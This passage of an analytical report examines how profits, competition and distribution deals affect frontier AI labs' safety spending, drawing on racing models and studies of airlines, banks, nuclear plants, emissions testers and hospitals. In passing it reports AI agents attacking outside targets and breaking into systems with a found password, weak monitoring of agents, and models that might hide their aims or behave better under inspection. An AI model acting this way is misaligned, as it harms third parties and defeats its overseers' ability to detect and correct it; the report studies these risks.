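Safety spending probably grew more slowly than revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high as a year earlier, while its revenue was nearly 15 times as high. If safety research's share of computing stayed constant, its cost relative to revenue fell by almost three-quarters. This doesn't mean Anthropic came to care less about safety. In early 2025 its computing and infrastructure cost two and a half times its revenue, so investors were paying for most of its research, including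 safety research, and revenue has only recently become large enough to cover that work.

The publication counts don't suggest a simple link with revenue either. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very quickly, but the safety share of published research rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, given the problems with Finke's data, but it is consistent with OpenAI giving its safety team much less than it had pledged while the company was growing.

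### What the spending has achieved

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its second, assesses the dangers from its own models between February and July. A blog post on computer security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the changes since the first report. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" in the same months that its quarterly revenue more than doubled. The risk from a lab's models can therefore grow even while the lab spends heavily on safety. That spending wasn't necessarily wasted, since the rating probably rose mainly because the models became more capable.

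Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, assessed Anthropic's work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

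The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the risk from Anthropic's models has been low so far mostly because the models' abilities are limited. Anthropic is spending billions of dollars to remove those limits.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models automating R&D was very low. Anthropic later gave METR much more access to private data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

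More money would presumably help with some of this, for example by paying for more researchers and better monitoring. But some of Anthropic's failures are hard to blame on a lack of money. The August report disclosed that the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic missed at the time. Its systems for monitoring its own agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automatic filtering people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Paying people to read ten times as many would add very little to the company's costs.

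Other problems need ideas that money can't quickly produce. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can do R&D tasks are now too easy to measure further progress, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a very capable model has no hidden aims. A larger budget could pay more people to work on these problems, but they may not finish before the next model is ready.

Some improvements depend mainly on what a lab's leaders are willing to accept. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones, and that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could make the second change without spending anything, although it might then have to delay a product its leaders wanted to release.

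## Does competition between labs push safety spending down?

A lab's leaders would find it easier to delay a product for safety reasons if they knew that their competitors would delay too. Without that assurance, a careful lab may lose business to a less careful one. Researchers have built several models of this problem, and in most of them competition makes labs less careful. The size of the effect depends largely on how much the leading lab gains over the others, which distributors can influence to some extent.

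### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms and explains that safety is subtracted because meeting higher safety standards slows development.

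Only the winning team's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

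s = μ / (en)

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model gives when μ is 3.

| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

More rivals raise the risk here because each team has less to lose by being careless. A team with four rivals wins only a fifth of the time, so it would be endangering a victory it probably won't have. Being careless still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

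Information raises the risk because the leader learns when a rival is close. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can take full precautions.

Both results have exceptions. If μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues also find that when capability matters little and enmity is low, risk can be lower if teams know every team's capability than if they know only their own. In later work cited in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), Emery-Xu and others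 found that revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The original result is therefore a poor argument for keeping labs' progress secret.

The model also leaves out customers. In it, safety only slows a team down, and nobody pays more for a safer product or leaves after a small accident. It therefore describes a race to a decisive breakthrough better than it describes the current market, where several labs sell models and replace them every few months.

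### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Jensen and colleagues let each lab buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. Its performance p is proportional to (computing for performance)^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(computing for safety)^α / p^θ

Here α measures how quickly computing improves safety, β measures how quickly it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If the labs are identical and θ is greater than α/β, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely.

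Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, and each lab responds to lower prices by using four times as much computing for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety computing doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by four. A lab that started with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, ends up with 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If θ were only 0.5, its odds would improve to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

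Nobody has a good estimate of θ, and it probably differs between kinds of harm. But the example shows how a lab could quadruple its safety research and still become more dangerous. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in 2026, when it raised its rating of misalignment risk even though its safety spending was almost certainly rising.

Helping only one lab has less predictable effects. A modest discount on computing can lower safety, for the same reason as a general price cut. A discount so large that the other labs can hardly compete raises safety, because the favoured lab can win easily and still pay for precautions. In this model, the most safety-conscious lab is the one that believes safety is hardest to achieve. Jensen and colleagues find that giving this lab the discount typically raises safety if it is much more worried than its rivals, but often lowers safety if it is only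 somewhat more worried.

These results apply most directly to cloud providers that offer a lab cheap computing as part of a larger deal. They apply less directly to a lower app store commission, which doesn't change the price of computing. The model also assumes a fixed set of labs and omits the other dangers of having one dominant lab.

### Why each lab might wait for the others

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits but might trigger a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

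Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and bring a 1% chance of disaster. The firm would continue even if its rival had stopped. If the chance of disaster were 4%, it would prefer to stop only if its rival stopped too. A monopolist also accepts some risk in this model, but competing firms can develop the technology further than a monopolist would.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither races past the point where both would be better off stopping, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if each has little trust that the other would ever stop. Faster detection eventually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the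 other stop.

A larger prize makes waiting less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner's advantage is so great that labs ignore the danger, however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to release a dangerous model anyway, a lab that waits still suffers the disaster and also loses the prize.

### What distribution does to the prize

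Suppose two equally good labs compete for a market. Each can finish its safety tests, or cut them short and release its model earlier. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally on average. Each lab that cuts its tests short raises the risk of a disaster, and that added risk has an expected cost of $1 billion for each of the two labs. The table shows one lab's expected profit, in billions of dollars, under four hypothetical arrangements.

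| Market | Both finish tests | Only this lab cuts tests | Only the rival cuts tests | Both cut tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default placement worth $10 billion, which the faster lab wins | 5 | 9 | −1 | 3 |
| $10 billion market, users switch quickly, faster lab gets 70% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| $10 billion market, users switch slowly, faster lab gets 55% | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Interchangeable models, $1 billion in total, which the faster lab wins | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

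When there is a single default assistant or users switch quickly, each lab earns more by cutting tests, whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs cut tests and earn $3 billion each, instead of the $5 billion each would earn if both kept them. Neither lab gains from cutting tests when users switch slowly or when the distributor treats the models as interchangeable.

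The default placement creates the strongest temptation to cut safety spending, because a lab with only a small lead wins the whole placement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this raises e, since the loser gets so little. A contract with a fixed starting date could make the temptation worse by giving each lab a deadline. If Apple instead let users choose among several assistants inside Siri, a lab that finished its tests a month late would lose much less.

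Interchangeable models reduce the temptation to rush, but they also leave labs with little money. If the tests cost $600 million, a lab with $500 million of profit could not pay for them. It would skip them even without a race, because skipping them would save $600 million and cost only $500 million. A distributor that bargains hard with every lab could therefore weaken the incentive to rush while also leaving labs less able to pay for careful work.

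Quick switching can also favour caution. Suppose customers notice that a rushed model is unreliable, and the lab that released it loses another $1.5 billion of business. Cutting tests is then no longer profitable in the second row, whatever the rival does. Users who multihome can move their work to another assistant the same day, so they quickly reward better models and punish worse ones. This makes labs more careful only if users can see what a lab skipped.

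*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing in a table like this one, then rejects its assumption that racing is the best reply to whatever a rival does. It argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race and raises everyone's risk, so restraint can be in a competitor's own interest. This objection is more convincing when labs compete over many releases than when two labs each choose once without seeing the other's choice. Even then, it requires a lab to expect its rivals to notice its restraint and respond to it.

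For now, being the default assistant seems to be worth fairly little to a lab. Anthropic spent almost ten times as much on R&D computing in six months as Apple reportedly pays Google in a year for the technology behind Siri, so labs are unlikely to spend that much just to win Siri. They would be much more tempted to compete for defaults if revenue from advertising or merchants made an assistant's default placement worth as much as Google's in search.

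Labs already benefit noticeably from releasing a better model, since paying customers switch more around major releases. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal changes may also have contributed. A lab that can lose business within a quarter has a strong reason to hurry its next release.

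Large buyers are also splitting their business among several labs. The Pentagon announced in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). When a buyer uses several suppliers, no lab can win the whole contract, but the buyer can more easily replace a lab that refuses a request on safety grounds.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, according to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the promise with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer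 made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that under their proposal, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The newsletter Memorandum interprets this as a conclusion that restraint by one lab alone may be self-defeating.

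Other labs made their promises conditional earlier. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety policy that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2025, Google had written that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

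Such clauses are reasonable in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm prefers to stop only if its rival does. A promise to stop when others stop could help start a joint slowdown if each lab can check what the others are doing. A promise to relax safety measures when others do is more worrying, because it lets the least careful lab lead the rest to weaken theirs. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the competitor limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. These clauses are good evidence that labs expect competition to put pressure on their safety measures, but they don't show that any lab has cut its safety spending.

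Reports of shorter testing are more direct evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation could speed up routine tests, but it doesn't necessarily replace the time people need to think of new things to try. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

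Some safety staff have left labs because of what they saw as misplaced priorities. When Jan Leike of the Superalignment team left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The State of AI reports that he had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, and that he told The Wall Street Journal its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He also warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

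According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger stayed, so people who agree about the size of the risk can disagree about whether working at a lab reduces it. Resignations are therefore a weak measure of safety spending, but Coxon's account matters because he blames competition rather than a lack of concern inside the company.

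### What Anthropic told investors, and how it defends itself

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also warns that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list a wide range of risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

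Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. It will admit outside evaluators, but wants any limits on progress to cover the whole industry. He thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Shareholder pressure can't fully explain this position. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Few companies have so much legal freedom to give up profit. Anthropic's leaders apparently believe that slowing down while other labs continued would do little good, even if their investors allowed it.

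One argument against a pause is that it would hand the lead to a less careful lab. After agents in an OpenAI test attacked outside targets without being told to, including the AI company Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all the labs slow down. The only step he committed Anthropic to take on its own was giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He writes that limiting the rate of progress requires agreement across the industry, some forms of which are legally difficult without government support. In November, Amodei wrote that the evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the laws he would like to see.

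The heads of rival companies welcomed the September proposal. Trent lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among those who agreed, but calls the slowdown a "moat" because it would protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly with the winning company guiding it.

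The companies' agreement fits the models above, in which labs can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race. But a lab also gives up very little by supporting a slowdown that won't begin until everyone else joins. The argument against pausing alone is strongest if the other labs would carry on as before. But a pause by a leading lab might alarm governments or encourage staff at other labs to demand the same. Nobody has tried it, so the size of these effects is unknown.

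### Where competition makes labs safer

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a lab publishes a safety technique that others can copy, or adopts a practice that attracts recruits and customers, its competitors want to match it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that he asks those who chose it for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have told them, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the race to the bottom is also real, and that a lab that leads to set an example also speeds up the field.

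He is an interested party, but the recruitment mechanism he describes is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily work elsewhere. It worked in both directions for Coxon, who joined Anthropic because of its reputation and left when he lost confidence. Recruits can also judge a lab's safety work much better than most customers can.

Business customers can compare how often models give wrong answers, leak data or delete files, and many can leave quickly, so a lab that neglects these failures should lose sales. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. In such markets a lab doesn't have to choose between winning and being careful, and θ is low or negative.

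Anthropic's reputation for restraint has attracted some customers and driven away others. Claude briefly led in downloads in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Because of the same refusal, President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

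Rivals also have a reason to publicise each other's failures. Amodei used the attacks by OpenAI's agents as a main argument for slowing down, although he added that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Mills describes one model that used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then reached someone's personal information. Competitors and journalists can use such an incident to embarrass a lab once they know about it, but they can do much less about a weakness that has not yet caused visible harm.

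Competition therefore probably helps most to prevent ordinary failures that customers can see, and helps somewhat to prevent public scandals. It offers little protection against a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or one that hides its aims from its developer, because buyers can't easily compare labs on these dangers. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Customers who know this might still buy Claude because they think the alternatives are no safer. In that case, even well-informed customers give Anthropic little reason to spend more on preventing such a catastrophe.

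## What happened to safety in other industries when profits or competition changed?

Frontier labs are young and publish little about what they spend on safety, so there is hardly any direct evidence on how profit or competition affects their safety work. Older industries have much longer records, and economists have studied accidents at airlines, risk-taking by banks, emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants, cheating at vehicle testing stations and deaths in hospitals. Competition seems to have made some of these industries less safe, but it made English hospitals safer once the government fixed their prices.

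### Airlines made less money, then had more accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She had no good data on safety spending, so she counted accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before, because accidents could themselves lower profits in the same year. She also controlled for flight length, airline experience, international and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year, such as better technology.

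When an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation in the study's data), its expected accident rate fell by 7.4%. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly no effect to a fall of about 15%.

The link between higher profits and fewer accidents became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. Differences in management between airlines are therefore unlikely to explain the link, even if good managers both make money and prevent accidents.

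Most of the effect came from smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. The accident data are too limited to prove that the two groups differ, but data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a clear difference. At small airlines, a margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more closely.

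Suppose a distributor took another five percentage points of a lab's revenue, and the lab's margin fell by the same amount. Accidents would rise by about 5% if labs behaved like the average airline in Rose's study, and by 11% to 15% if they behaved like the smaller airlines in it. Labs differ from airlines in too many ways for these figures to be forecasts, but the figures suggest that a slightly higher commission would have a modest effect on ordinary accidents.

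A later study by Madsen, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a goal. Perhaps an airline close to its goal postpones small expenses that an airline far from it would pay. A lab with billions in the bank could do the same shortly before reporting its results to shareholders.

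### Banks with less valuable charters took more risk

Airlines may have cut safety because they were short of cash. Research on banks examines another possible reason, that a firm with smaller future profits has less to lose. Keeley writes that American deposit insurance appeared to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years, but major problems appeared in the early 1980s. In the study described earlier, he found that measures of bank risk rose as charters lost value in the 1960s and 1970s. He expected banks to take more risk by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

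It is hard to be sure that lower charter values caused banks to take more risk. Interest rates and banking rules also changed a lot in those decades, and investors pay less for a bank they know is risky. Later studies of charter values and risk have had mixed results.

Deposit insurance probably made the problem worse. Insured depositors had little reason to check how their bank used their money, and the bank paid the same insurance rate whatever risks it took. A frontier lab is in a similar position on catastrophic harm, because its customers don't pay less when its models become more dangerous to outsiders.

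### Nuclear plants lost money when they shut down

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at the sold reactors, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The study compared changes at these reactors with changes at the reactors that utilities kept, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. Its safety measures were fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction.

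In an article about this research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. At a hypothetical operating profit of $20 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $480,000 for each day it is idle. The old utilities could charge prices that covered their costs, so they had less to gain from preventing shutdowns. Other researchers found that output at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, which also suggests that the new owners ran them better.

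The evidence for an improvement has since weakened. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The sales apparently didn't make these shutdowns more common, but it is doubtful that they made them rarer.

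Even Hausman's original result depends on a strong regulator. An owner loses money over a safety problem only if the problem stops the plant, and sometimes the plant stops only because the regulator steps in. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or at a plant close to closure, whose owner might skip repairs because few future profits are left to protect.

Evidence from reactor licensing also suggests that regulators' scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer reviews before they received an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. The pattern held with many statistical controls and in alternative versions of the analysis. Regulators may have used the time to find and fix problems, although reactors with long reviews could also have differed in other ways. Reviews took longer where state governments were more involved,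 with a one-standard-deviation increase in their participation associated with a 9% longer wait for a licence. If both relationships were causal, state involvement would have made reactors safer but cost their owners money through delay.

### Vehicle testers with more rivals passed more cars

Unlike airline passengers, who want a safe flight, drivers with polluting cars usually want to pass their emissions test anyway. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could do so by being lenient, and then earn far more from repairing and servicing their cars.

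On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, which means that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six rivals.

Bennett and colleagues did not see anyone cheat, and facilities in busy areas might test different kinds of cars. But they controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and several other results are hard to explain without cheating:

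- Rivals had no such effect at facilities that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.
- The effect was large for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- New facilities responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. Many were struggling to survive, and 40% closed within a year.
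- Rivals had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch facilities.

A lab has less reason to prevent ordinary failures when its users find it hard to leave. But the luxury cars suggest that a lab with loyal users could also find it easier to keep some precautions that protect other people, because users who dislike them are unlikely to leave. For example, a filter for dangerous biology questions will sometimes block a legitimate researcher, who may then try a rival's assistant. Labs are under more pressure to loosen the filter when people switch easily.

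Sweden tried to avoid this problem when it ended a state monopoly on roadworthiness tests in 2010. Testing firms can't sell repairs, they set their own prices, and a government agency visits stations and analyses their results. Even so, one more rival raised a typical station's pass rate by between 0.8% and 1.9%, depending on the estimation method. Separating testing from repairs evidently didn't remove the incentive to please customers. Outside evaluators of AI models could face the same incentive if labs choose and pay them.

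### Hospitals competed on price, then on quality

A distributor bargaining with several labs can push down a lab's price by threatening to use a different model. The closest match among the industries discussed here is Britain's National Health Service in the 1990s, when hospitals set their own prices and competed for annual contracts from public buyers, mainly local health authorities.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive, and quality by the death rate among heart attack patients. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. The researchers could therefore check whether death rates in areas with many hospitals changed when the policy did.

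Competition among hospitals raised the death rate and shortened waiting times. Hospital Healthcare reports that the harm more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology. Buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of treatment. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive areas reduced the aspects of quality that nobody measured.

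In 2006 the government introduced a new kind of hospital competition in England. It fixed the price of treatment and gave patients more choice of hospital, so hospitals had to compete on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster in areas with more competition. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* summarises a study by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper with a similar result. Patients in competitive areas had shorter stays and were less likely to die, and their treatment cost the same as elsewhere. Propper has now worked on studies that found opposite effects of competition under the old and new systems.

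This comparison has weaknesses. People rarely choose a hospital during a heart attack, so the death rate is useful only as a sign of how well a hospital is run overall. Hospitals with many other hospitals nearby are mostly in cities, and may have changed for reasons other than competition. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the research and questioned whether it supported the government's later plans to extend competition.

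The studies of the 1990s also measured competition rather than hospitals' margins. Thinner margins may have left hospitals with less money for treatment, or managers may have moved staff from treatment to shortening waiting lists. The second explanation would be more worrying for AI, because even a rich lab could shift its staff in this way. Before Apple chooses a model for Siri, it can compare labs' prices and test how quickly and accurately their models answer. It would have much more trouble testing whether a model might help an expert build a weapon. A lab that wanted the contract could move researchers from preventing such misuse to improving speed and accuracy without cutting its total budget.

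### How frontier labs compare

The table sorts these cases by four conditions that seem to have affected the results. The last row describes frontier labs.

| Case | Could customers observe safety? | Did a regulator enforce a minimum? | Was the firm short of cash? | Who bore the harm? | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines with lower profits | Only partly | Yes | Some smaller ones probably were | Mostly passengers and crew | Worse at smaller airlines |
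| Banks with less valuable charters | Insured depositors had little reason to look | Yes, but banks could still take more risk | Some held little capital | Largely the deposit insurer | Probably worse |
| Nuclear plants sold to private owners | No, but shutdowns cost the owner money | Yes, strictly | Usually not | Owners for shutdowns, neighbours for a disaster | No worse, perhaps better |
| Vehicle testers with more rivals | They wanted leniency | Only weakly | Many new ones were | People who breathed the air | Worse |
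| Hospitals competing on price | Waiting times, but not quality of treatment | Mainly targets for waiting times | Unclear | Patients | Worse |
| Hospitals competing at fixed prices | Partly | The government also fixed prices | Unclear | Patients | Better |
| Frontier labs | Ordinary failures, but not catastrophic risks | Not in the way that aviation or nuclear regulators do | The richest are not, but smaller ones may be | Customers for ordinary failures, everyone for catastrophes | |

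Competition could reduce the ordinary failures that business customers can see, just as it improved safety in hospitals with fixed prices. A buyer that cares mostly about price would weaken this effect, particularly if it tests models only briefly before signing a contract.

The nuclear results are less encouraging for AI, which lacks a strong regulator. Outside evaluators such as METR can criticise a lab, but no American agency licenses frontier models as the nuclear regulator licenses reactors. A lab that discovers a serious weakness can often keep selling the model while it works on a fix. Because it doesn't lose income as a reactor's owner does in a shutdown, it has less reason to look for weaknesses.

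Anthropic has plenty of cash, and in that respect it is more like the large airlines in Rose's study than the small ones. But if the large airlines stayed safe through years of low profits because the aviation regulator watched them closely, size and wealth might not protect a lab's safety work in the same way. The small airlines are a better guide to developers such as MiniMax, for which a basic set of safety tests could be a substantial expense.

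Labs also differ from all these firms because the same model might book the wrong flight for a customer and help a criminal attack a stranger's computer. If higher profits or stronger competition reduced only the failures that harm customers, the total number of incidents might fall even if the risk to outsiders stayed the same or grew.

### Why catastrophes are the hardest to predict from these records

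Airline accidents are rare, but Rose had roughly 980 to study, about 120 of them fatal. Even with that many, she could only just detect an effect of profits, and earlier studies with shorter records found little. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to Rose's record of airline accidents.

Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 61%. If low profits doubled each lab's annual risk to 2%, that chance would still be 36%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that low profits had done no harm, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to collect more data.

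Researchers often study smaller events instead of disasters. Hausman says that the risk of a disaster at a nuclear plant can't be measured directly, but presumes that fires and malfunctions are more common where that risk is higher. For AI, one could similarly count how often an agent exceeds its permissions or a safeguard fails. Such counts are useful if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones, as they often do in aviation.

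Reports of minor incidents can also mislead. In Rose's data, international flights had 35% more accidents than domestic ones, but almost no reported incidents. She thinks airlines probably failed to report many incidents abroad, where the regulator had less information. Large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher, perhaps because they had more incidents or because they reported them more fully. A lab that monitors its agents closely could likewise report more failures than a careless competitor.

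A model that hides its aims from its developer might cause few small incidents before a large one, and training that removes visible mistakes could even make it look safer. Airlines and reactors can have hidden defects too, but such a model might behave better during an inspection, which an aircraft can't do.

Of the industries in the table, nuclear power comes closest to AI in the size of the worst accident. But American law limits what a plant's owner would have to pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the required coverage at about $660 million, just over 1% of the damage from a hypothetical $50 billion accident. The threat of losing income from a shutdown may therefore explain why owners prevent ordinary malfunctions, but it gives them much less reason to pay for protection that would matter only in a disaster.

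## Which rules on distribution and safety would raise safety spending?

Distributors have a power over AI products similar to that of regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a nuclear reactor. Apple can drop an assistant from the App Store, and Amazon can stop reselling a model. Rules about distribution therefore affect both a lab's income and how easily a distributor can make the lab take precautions.

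### Apple's threat to remove Grok

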